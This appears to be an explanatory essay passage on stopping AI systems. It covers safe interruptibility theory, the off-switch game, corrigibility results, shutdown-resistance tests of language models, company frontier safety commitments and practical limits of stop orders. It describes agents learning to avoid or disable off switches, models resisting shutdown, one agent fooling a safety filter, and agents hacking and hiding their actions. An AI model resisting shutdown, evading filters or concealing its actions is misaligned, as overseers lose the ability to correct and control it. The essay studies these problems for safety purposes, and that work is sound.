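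Nahar and colleagues ran a study with 29 practitioners. Some read ordinary stories about AI going wrong, while others read surprising and severe ones related to their own systems. The second group spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms and found more kinds of them. The study is a useful model for research because it compares two methods directly, but it measured how much attention people paid and did not test whether their products became safer.

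### A study that could

A large company could run an experiment on its own reviews. It would give every highly dangerous project a full review and leave trivial changes out of the experiment. A computer would randomly assign each remaining project either to the company's ordinary checks or to an early, full review, in which reviewers could use the system and delay its launch. Every project would still have to comply with the law and the company's existing rules, so nobody would lose any protection.

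Each team would save a copy of its system before the main review and another at launch. Outside testers would examine both copies without knowing which kind of review the project had received. They would look for faults listed in advance, which for the debt agent might include threats, unfair payment plans and a failure to stop on command. If the fully reviewed systems had fewer serious faults at launch, the review would probably be the reason, because projects were assigned to the two groups at random. The earlier copies would show how many faults engineers fixed without a full review.

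The researchers would also need to record cancelled projects and estimate what the public lost by not having them. Otherwise a committee that rejected every project would get a perfect score. To study ideas that employees never propose, the company could announce compulsory reviews in some departments a year before others and compare the departments' early plans.

Suppose the ordinary checks left serious faults in 20% of systems and a full review cut this to 10%. By a standard calculation, the study would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft's sensitive use team handles enough cases in a year to fill both groups, so this number is realistic for a large company.

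To detect an effect on rare disasters, the study would need about 47,000 projects in each group, assuming that one project in 1,000 caused a disaster and the review halved that rate. A more practical test would be to give reviewers the original files of old projects, including some that later went badly wrong, and see which ones they would have stopped. The files would have to come from little-known cases, because reviewers would recognise well-known ones such as the Bing chatbot.

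The researchers would need a contract that let them publish whatever they found, because the experiment would be of little use if the company could suppress an embarrassing result. Few companies are likely to volunteer for that. A regulator could ask for such a trial when a company changes its review process, as Meta did when it began automating its risk reviews. Meta could have introduced the new system in randomly chosen teams first and let outsiders compare their products with those of other teams.

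## When a learning system can be interrupted without learning to avoid it

Engineers can build a stop button for the hospital debt agent, and a reviewer can insist that they test it, but an agent that learns may still learn to keep people from pressing it, even if nobody programs it to. If the agent scores nothing while it is stopped, it can learn to avoid stops the same way it learns to avoid anything else that lowers its score.

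Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, worked out conditions under which a learning system will not learn to avoid interruption. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Laurent Orseau at Google DeepMind, which Google had promised an ethics board two years earlier. Newspapers called their idea Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that this was misleading, because a kill switch is easy to install and the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

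### A robot that learns to stay indoors

Orseau and Armstrong studied reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The designers set the rewards to reflect what they want done, and the system has no other measure of success.

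The paper's example is a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside and bring boxes in. Suppose bringing in a box earns 1 and sorting earns 0.8 (the paper uses 0.6). The outdoor work matters more, so the robot should go out. But it rains half the time, and an operator then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it 0. The average trip is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, less than sorting earns, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

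The robot has found the best policy for the job as it experienced it, in which half of all trips earn no reward, so it hasn't malfunctioned. But the operator never meant the rescues to be part of the job. Here the only damage is a pile of wet boxes, but a robot that could reach the operator's remote control might learn to hide it, go out in all weathers and earn a reward of 1 every time.

### Interruptions that look like the robot's own choices

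Orseau and Armstrong's main idea is that an interruption should change the robot's behaviour but not its observations. When the operator presses the button, the robot temporarily follows a different policy, such as "drive back inside". The data it learns from then looks as if the robot itself decided to drive back.

An interruption scheme has three parts:

- I, a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when the operator has pressed the button and 0 otherwise.
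- θ, a cap on the probability that the interruption takes effect.
- π′, the policy the robot follows while interrupted.

If π is the robot's own policy, the probability that it takes action a is

P(a) = θI × π′(a) + (1 − θI) × π(a)

When the button is pressed and θ is 0.9, the robot follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its own policy otherwise. The button sometimes fails by design, because the robot has to discover what its own choices lead to. If the operator stopped every outdoor trip, the robot could never learn that bringing in a box earns a reward of 1. The scheme therefore lets θ start low and rise towards 1 as the robot learns.

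The definition of safe interruptibility compares two quantities. At time t, take everything that has happened to the robot so far, interruptions included, and suppose that nobody will interrupt it again. Let B(t) be the future reward it could expect from the best possible policy, and V(t) what it could expect from its own. The robot's policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π′, some sequence of θ rising to 1 gives

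B(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞

(A weaker version requires only the average gap to vanish.) In other words, however often people have stopped the robot, it ends up acting as if they never will again. It therefore has no reason to hide the stop button or to press it.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of scores, Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action the robot receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′ and adjusts the old score. Q-learning adjusts it like this:

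Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

Sarsa does it like this:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far one new experience moves the score, and γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The methods differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses max Q(s′, ·), the score of the best action available in the new situation, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the score of a′, the action the robot takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

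At the door, the warehouse robot can stay in and sort, which is worth 0.8, or go out, which earns nothing in itself. Once outside, it can bring in a box for 1 or drive back empty for 0, and either action ends the job. The operator forces it to drive back on half its trips. If we ignore the discount factor γ, Q-learning and Sarsa both correctly learn that bringing in a box is worth 1 and driving back is worth 0. Q-learning then values going out at the better of the two, which is 1, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa values going out at the average over the actions the robot actually took next, including the forced ones. That average is 0.5, which is less than sorting is worth, so the robot stays in.

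Sarsa needs only a small change. In a variant Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa, the robot updates its score using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action the interruption forced on it.

Even a Q-learning robot learns to avoid interruption unless the data record the interruption as a decision to drive back. If the operator instead picks the robot up while it is trying to bring in a box, the data show that "bring in a box" earned 0 half the time. The score for that action falls to 0.5, and the Q-learning robot stays indoors too.

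### The conditions of the theorem

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under these conditions, and Safe Sarsa needs essentially the same ones:

- The number of situations is finite, and the robot can get from any of them to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The learning rates for each action add up to infinity over time, but their squares add up to a finite number. The robot then keeps learning for long enough, and its scores still settle down.
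- Despite the interruptions, the robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often, while its own policy gradually comes to pick the action with the highest score.
- θ rises to 1.

One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t counts the robot's steps and c is a positive constant no greater than 1, provided the robot's random exploration decreases at a similar rate. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, a pressed button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the robot fewer chances to learn. The robot makes a new random draw at every step, so an operator who keeps pressing would soon interrupt it, though perhaps not soon enough if the robot is at the edge of a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster.

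The first condition excludes many real tasks because it requires that the robot can recover from any mistake, and the debt agent cannot unsend a cruel letter. Orseau and Armstrong also proved the weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, including worlds with irreversible mistakes. Nobody could run this agent, but it is still a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system is bound to resist interruption.

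### The button in the grid

Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind tested interruptibility in a simple computer game in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. The shorter path runs through a square where, half the time, the game holds the agent in place until the round ends. The agent can instead take a longer route over a button that turns this interruption off.

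The researchers trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly towards whatever earned more reward, learned to press the button. As the theory predicts, Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. But Rainbow avoided this only after the researchers changed its code so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it instead of the one it had attempted. The robot that the operator picks up fails because it doesn't learn from the forced action.

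Rainbow's indifference lowered its score in another of the games. The agent could drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but drinking made most of its later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it calculated the value of drinking as if it would then walk straight to the gold. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update learned to avoid the flask. A robot designed to ignore interruptions may therefore also ignore damage to its own motors.

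*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that whether a method learns to avoid interruption depends on the quantity it optimises. Leike and colleagues had explained the difference by whether a method learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about the best policy, as Q-learning does, but one version of Sarsa ignores interruptions too. Some methods look only at the total reward each policy earned. They treat an interruption like any other obstacle, and can favour policies that hide from the overseer or disable the switch. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

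### The off-switch game

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classifies methods like Q-learning as "ignorance", since the agent behaves as if nobody will ever stop it. Ignorance is fine when the operator stops the robot because of rain. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had chosen the right rewards, so the robot had nothing to learn about its job from an interruption. But if a hospital stops the debt-collection agent because it is threatening a patient, the agent should learn not to make threats.

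Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a machine that does take the hint. Its goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind that is worth U to the person, and it has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the person then lets it go ahead or switches it off. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

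Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the machine's beliefs about U, and p(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The machine prefers to wait when Δ is positive.

Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average. A person who never errs would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and Δ is 6. If the person gets a fifth of the decisions wrong, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2, so it is still the best option. The table repeats the calculation for more confident machines.

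| Chance of +10 (otherwise −20) | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a perfect person | Wait for a person who errs a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for the decision of a person who never makes mistakes is never worse for the machine than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The guarantee doesn't hold if the person can make mistakes. In that case, the machine that assigns a 100% probability to +10 gets 10 by acting and only 8 by waiting, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch.

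The machine in the middle row is more troubling because it goes ahead even though it calculates a one-in-ten chance of serious harm. Its expected loss from the person wrongly stopping a good action is greater than its expected gain from the person rightly stopping a bad one.

Sometimes a machine shouldn't let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car. Designers also can't solve the problem of machines resisting shutdown by making them doubt everything, because a machine with no idea what people want is useless. And in the off-switch game, the machine can learn how much a person values its action only from that person, whereas a real machine might disable the switch, find the answer somewhere else and then decide for itself.

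### Machines with the wrong beliefs

A year before the off-switch game, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that uncertainty about what people want would not be enough. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. At a minimum, a corrigible system lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure that any new system it builds is corrigible too. Safe interruptibility requires much less, and a robot could meet that standard without ever reporting a broken stop button.

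One example is a machine that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and learn for itself what satisfies them. Its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are unhappy. The machine might use their feedback to learn whether people prefer opiates or stimulants, but still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them, because it is uncertain about the details but not about its mistaken goal.

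*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of a similar failure. An action is worth 2 − 52k to a person, where k is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. When k is 1, the action does 50 units of harm, but the faulty machine values it at +54. The machine ignores an order to shut down because it calculates that the action is good whether k is 0 or 1. The harm occurs in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 units, which is more than the person could gain from all the other cases together.

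Carey then hard-coded the machine to shut down when ordered to. A careful person could now expect to gain by telling the machine to take a safe action worth 1 and shutting it down if it disobeyed. Nine machines in ten are sound and yield 1, while the faulty one yields 0, so the average is 0.9. But the gain disappeared again once the machine could take a route around the place where the order worked.

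Supporters of the off-switch game can fairly reply that any proof fails if a programmer implements it wrongly, including the proofs about Q-learning. But people mostly need an off switch when something goes wrong that the designers did not foresee. Carey recommends making shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the machine's entire model of what people value. The two ideas can work together, because a machine that is uncertain about its own judgement has less incentive to bypass the module.

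*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a machine with sound beliefs might also refuse to wait. Suppose a digital assistant thinks that an expensive hotel is worth anything between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking the room straight away is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5, so the assistant would do better not to ask if it misheard slightly more than 1% of the owner's answers. Neth adds that some machines may not value the answer at all, either because they give extra weight to worst cases and prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead them, or because they doubt they will reason correctly from what they learn.

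### Recent attempts to build in deference

Designers could instead reward the machine for accepting shutdown, but Soares and colleagues showed that the right reward is hard to set. Too small a reward gives the machine an incentive to prevent shutdown, while too large a reward gives it an incentive to provoke shutdown, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to make people press the button. Exactly the right reward would make the machine indifferent to shutdown, but it would then have no incentive to preserve the button and might dismantle it if the parts were slightly useful.

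Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no single reward can guarantee everything Soares and colleagues wanted when the machine can tamper with its reward and some disasters score well. He instead uses five separate scores in strict order of importance: waiting for the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The scores are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for a failure on something more important. He also proved that if the machine learns the scores with only small errors, the chance of a violation stays small.

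In the basic version of Nayebi's design, however, the machine always waits for approval before it acts, and a hospital would not want a debt agent that needed approval for every letter. It is also unclear how to give a language model five ranked goals that stay separate, because developers usually train these models on a single combined score.

Another approach is to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grids without preferring long games to short ones. Such an agent has less reason to resist shutdown, but it also passes up coins it could collect by prolonging the game. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) shows that this loss can be arbitrarily large. A cleaning robot built this way might have little reason to charge its battery.

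*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to rewrite an agent's goal so that the agent pursues the original task but does nothing to avoid being updated. The method worked in simple grid environments, and with language models on coding problems when researchers put the rewritten goal in the instructions. These results are encouraging, though testing models that were instructed to follow the goal gives weaker evidence than testing models that have it.

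Thorstad doubts that shutdown is as hard as many theorists believe. A dog that wants to eat something it found in the street may still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, a machine that would prefer to keep running may prefer to stop once somebody asks, because the request is evidence that something is wrong. This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, and it is fairly plausible for language models, which have learned from human writing what an urgent request means. But the machine also has to care that something is wrong. Carey's faulty machine received its order clearly and still did not stop.

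### Agents that can reason about being stopped

A warehouse robot learns about interruptions only by experiencing them, but an agent built on a language model has been trained on text about off switches and can infer from an operator's email that someone plans to stop it. No choice of update rule can keep this information from the agent. Current agents usually stop when asked, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the seven models tested stopped in every scenario.

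Some agents explained that they had work to finish, and others doubted that the request was genuine. The doubt can be reasonable, because if an agent obeyed any text that told it to stop, an attacker could halt it by hiding such text in a file. An agent therefore needs a way to check who sent the request, and the theories above mostly assume it has one.

The lesson about how to treat interruptions in training carries over best. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which include A2C. Leike and colleagues list these as not safely interruptible without changes, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every such method has an easy fix.

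Suppose operators sometimes stop the debt agent during training because it has threatened a patient. If the developers give the unfinished run a score of zero, the agent may learn to threaten less or to hide its threats. If they throw the run away, the agent learns only from the threats nobody noticed, some of which brought in money, so threatening looks more profitable than it is. Orseau and Armstrong warned in a footnote that removing interrupted runs is likely to introduce a bias. Penalising the threat without adding a penalty for the stop would probably be better, though no theorem guarantees that this works for a language model.

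The off-switch game applies less directly to language models, because they have no explicit list of probabilities for what the user wants. It still points to a danger that grows as models improve. An agent that outperforms its operator at most tasks may be right to think that the operator makes more mistakes, and in the game that is a reason to act without asking. Where a mistake would be serious, an agent's willingness to stop should not depend on its own estimate of who is more likely to be right.

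Reviewers who want to know more than whether the button works could ask the engineers how training scored the runs that people stopped. They could also ask for a test like the one in the grid, where the agent can disable the button and would gain from doing so.

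## What companies promise about stopping their systems and what they can do

An agent that accepts every order to stop can still leave problems behind, and the person giving the order may control only part of what needs to be stopped. Most of the companies' public promises concern training and releasing models, which the developer controls. A customer whose agent is misbehaving needs more ordinary tools, such as a way to end the task and cut off the agent's access before it does more harm.

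### Five things "stop" can mean

| Kind of stop | Who can do it | How fast | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one task | The user, or the company running the agent | Seconds, if engineers have built a way to do it | Half-finished work, and jobs the agent has passed on |
| Revoke an agent's access | Whoever controls its accounts and passwords | Seconds to hours, because some systems honour a login until it expires | Everything the agent has already done |
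| Restore an older version | The developer, for the model; the customer, for its own software and data | Minutes to days | The newer version's effects, and the older version's faults |
| Withdraw a model | The developer or cloud company, for copies on its own computers | Minutes, or months if customers get notice | Downloaded copies, and customers without a replacement |
| Halt training | The developer's managers | Minutes to hours | A saved copy of the half-trained model, and every model already released |

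The times are approximate and count only from the moment somebody decides to act. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and took several days to start restoring the older version. OpenAI first had to realise that the complaints pointed to a real fault, which was probably harder than replacing the model.

### An agent halfway through a database

Suppose an electricity company uses an agent to move two million customers from an old billing database to a new one. The agent copies 500 records a second, in batches of 10,000, and after each batch it switches off billing for those customers in the old system. After 40 minutes, when the agent has moved about 1.2 million customers, an engineer notices that it has been entering monthly payments as weekly ones and orders it to stop.

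If the stop order takes 35 seconds to work, like the one OpenAI built for its research computers, the agent spoils up to 17,500 more records, far fewer than the 1.2 million it had moved before anybody noticed. Checking the first thousand records would have helped the company far more than stopping the agent faster.

Ending the task may leave a batch half written. Many databases can prevent this by grouping changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. Without transactions, several thousand customers could end up in both systems and get two bills. In either case, 1.2 million people are now in a database that will charge them every week, starting tonight, so the engineer has to stop the billing software as well as the agent she has already stopped.

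She should also revoke the agent's access, because it may have scheduled a job for midnight to move the customers it skipped, and that job could run under the agent's account after the agent has stopped. But if she revokes access too early, the agent may be unable to save its list of finished batches, which she will need for the repair.

Restoring an older version of the agent would not correct any records. The company could restore the old database from that morning's backup, but it would lose any payments and changes of address made since then. If the agent has already emailed 1.2 million people about their new accounts, restoring a backup will not unsend the emails.

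The developer might withdraw the model if other customers reported the same fault. The electricity company would then have two partly correct databases and a replacement model that nobody had tried on the job. Halting the training of future models would not help the electricity company.

As a default, it seems right for an agent that is told to stop to report what it has done and wait, without trying to undo its work. An agent that misunderstood the payments might also misunderstand the repair, and the engineer asked it to stop, not to begin a second enormous job. Microsoft plans to test its models on a similar case, in which a model has to stop a file transfer without reversing the steps it has already finished, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

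But waiting is safe only if someone planned for it. The company could have kept all billing on the old system until the two million new records passed a check. An agent that stopped halfway would then have harmed nobody.

### What companies promise to hold back

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Others joined later, according to the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable. If it could not keep the risks below them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. In the same article, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitment to halt their models.

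These promises apply to the company, but they are voluntary. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) lets each company set its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government, and judge whether a model has crossed them. A company may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. It must say what it will do if a model crosses a threshold, but the text does not specifically require it to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous after release.

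The signatories agreed to put the details into frontier safety frameworks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and that was the newest version on the company's list in July.

Google's framework is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. One of these levels covers models that could give serious help with cyberattacks. If a model reaches that level, an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases it externally. The only condition for developing the model further or using it inside the company is adequate security for its weights.

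This is in tension with the Seoul promise not to "develop" a model whose risks the company cannot control. Google could reply that outside criminals can't use a model kept inside the company, which is mostly true as long as its security holds. That reply is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. The framework partly addresses this danger by requiring the same approval before models that could greatly speed up AI research are put to "high-risk" internal uses, such as building Google's own security systems. But Google can continue to develop such a model without that approval.

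Google can also treat the added risk from releasing a model as low if a rival has already released an equally capable one with few safeguards. This is sensible for a single decision, because withholding a model protects hardly anyone when a similarly dangerous one is freely available. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the safety standard for the rest.

The new version adds a lower level for models that might be able to get around basic oversight, where Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". At this level, Google will assess the risk periodically and, if necessary, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The framework has no procedure for withdrawing a model after release or halting a training run, although Google may update its safety assessment after an incident and could presumably decide to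 do either.

It is also unclear who would decide, because the one-paragraph governance section refers to clearly defined responsibilities without naming the people or committees that hold them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the lower risk levels and stronger security but calls the governance section thin and finds little outside accountability.

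### What companies tell their models

A company's promise to stop its agent does not help much if the agent ignores the order, so some companies also write rules for the models themselves. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reported that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task.

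Under Microsoft's draft rules, models must respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). They may not give themselves more access, hide their actions from human auditors or continue autonomous work after their authorisation expires. The companies that run the models, called operators, can customise much of the models' behaviour but can't switch these rules off. An operator's policies take priority over a user's instructions.

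Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that the model has to fail a task rather than break a rule to complete it. Suppose the database agent needs administrator rights to move the last 300 customers and finds an administrator's password in an old file. It should leave those customers where they are and report the problem.

The rule on expiry is useful because it doesn't depend on anybody noticing a fault. If the electricity company authorises the agent until six, the agent should stop at six even if the engineer has gone home. The expiry could also come at a bad moment, so the company would have to choose the time carefully or let the agent finish its current batch.

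Microsoft has not yet used the code to train its models, so for now it does not constrain them. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that a revised version, due towards the end of 2026, will guide development from 2027. Microsoft AI also plans to test 15 basic behaviours. InfoCom notes that the published examples are artificial conversations, which would be weak evidence of what a model does with real access to a database.

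In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Model Spec is now based on models being faithful to what people intend, within firm limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what someone wants, and use judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation.

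Judgement would help the database agent see that "stop" probably allows it to save its list of finished batches, but it might also lead the agent to conclude that the engineer would prefer the last 800,000 customers to be moved. The spec is an instruction to the model, not a draft, but OpenAI still has to train its models to follow it. Current models do not always stop when told to.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in an essay posted on X in October 2026 that companies should treat AI models like insiders with access to important systems, who might make mistakes or fall under somebody else's control. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, gives Nadella's advice as "Trust the model the least". Nadella wants an authorised person to always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task, without needing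 the model's cooperation.

NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) reports that Nadella also thinks a separate model or mechanism should help check high-impact actions, and that companies should keep tamper-resistant records of what each model did. The customer would decide what the model can access, and the model could not grant itself more permissions. The electricity company could then cut off the agent's access to the database even if the agent did not stop on its own.

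This is a better basis for an emergency stop than a rule the model has to follow, because people are most likely to need one when the model is already ignoring its rules. The rules still matter because a cooperative agent can finish a batch cleanly and report where it stopped, which an agent that loses its connection can't do. Nadella's essay advises every company that uses AI but doesn't commit Microsoft to anything. The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* describes it as a personal view with no timeline, technical standard or company policy attached.

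### A late report and some unreleased models

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was an early test of the Seoul commitments. The company made the model available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model for safety but had not published a card because the release was "experimental". By then anyone with a Google account could use the model for free.

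In August 2025 TIME reported that 60 British politicians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers. Google has a reasonable defence, because the promises include public transparency but set no deadline for it. The politicians also had a point, because outsiders can't question a decision to release a model if they see the evidence weeks afterwards.

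The delay mattered more because the model was not plainly harmless. Google later wrote in its Gemini 2.5 technical report that the Pro version had passed an "alert threshold" for cyberattacks, an early warning that a model may soon reach the critical level. The model had not reached that level, so Google's framework did not require the company to hold it back.

By late 2026, only the companies that built them could use some of the most worrying models. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

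OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An unreleased model can still write the company's code and run on its computers. Axios relied on the opinions of frightened employees, who may be wrong. If they are right, a framework that mainly controls release would take effect too late.

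Both companies can decline to release a model. It is harder for them to decide whether to stop training and using one that speeds up their own researchers, especially when each expects the other to continue.

### Waymo's cars and the freeways

Waymo, which Alphabet also owns, is a clearer example of a company withdrawing a system on a large scale. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways, after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

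The car that met the patrol evidently misjudged what the officers wanted. Waymo could still take every car off the freeways, because it owns the cars and controls where they may drive. No car had to detect the mistake first. This is close to what Nadella wants for AI agents, with the decision to stop made outside the system that made the error.

Fleet-wide control also let Waymo stop only part of its service. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. An all-or-nothing switch would have been harder to use, because the company and its passengers would have lost much more each time.

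A driverless car also has to stop somewhere safe, because one standing in the middle of a junction may block an ambulance. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked the road. Waymo explained that the cars had sent its remote staff so many requests to confirm what to do that the answers came late. The company suspended the service and instructed the cars to pull over, then returned them to their depots in groups.

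Withdrawing a fleet can also make people less safe. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. If that holds on freeways, some passengers who switched to ordinary taxis during the pause were in more danger. The figure comes from the company and excludes blocked roads and confused police officers, so it can't settle whether California was right. But it is a good reason to keep pauses narrow and end them once the fault is fixed.

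Companies sometimes recall a system before they have a fix. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reported that one of the two recalls had no remedy yet. Until engineers find one, a company can only limit where and when its cars drive.

### What a stop order cannot reach

Unlike Waymo, which can count its cars, a company may not know how many jobs its agent has handed to other agents. The database agent might start ten smaller agents, each with its own login, and ending the first agent's task would leave the others running. The number of agents can grow quickly. In July 2026, agents hacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests, and some tried to hide what they had done. *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, puts their number at roughly 700. *'Insider risks': Microsoft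 CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*, in Financial Express, puts it at over a thousand.

Engineers can reduce the danger by giving every helper a permission that expires after five minutes and that only the main agent's controller can renew. When an engineer stops the main agent, the helpers lose access within five minutes without anyone having to find them. However, a brief network fault may also stop a job that is running properly.

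Some actions are complete before anyone can object. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* mentions an Anthropic model that sent the police a false tip in a murder case. Shutting the model down afterwards would not have removed the tip from the file or helped anyone the police suspected because of it. For such actions, a required approval or a delay works better than a shutdown. The electricity company could hold the agent's emails for ten minutes before sending them, with almost no disruption to its work.

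A model is harder to withdraw when customers rely on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. Unlike most of those users, who lost something they liked, a hospital or an army could lose something it needs. That risk partly explains why Google reportedly accepted a Pentagon contract that gave it no veto over operations. Customers can prepare by keeping a tested alternative, such as a second model or staff who still know how to do the work by hand.

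A customer can also move its data elsewhere, as an Israeli military unit may have done before Microsoft disabled some of the unit's Azure services in 2025.

Developers lose nearly all control over a model once they publish its weights for download. In November 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can stop distributing it and warn people, but anyone who has a copy can ignore the warning and remove the safeguards.

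Open weights let customers run their own copy of a model without depending on a distant company's decisions, and let outside researchers study it closely. Google's framework allows the company to accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. That judgement may often be right, but a company can't take back weights it has published, so its review has to catch any problems before release.

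### What the law requires

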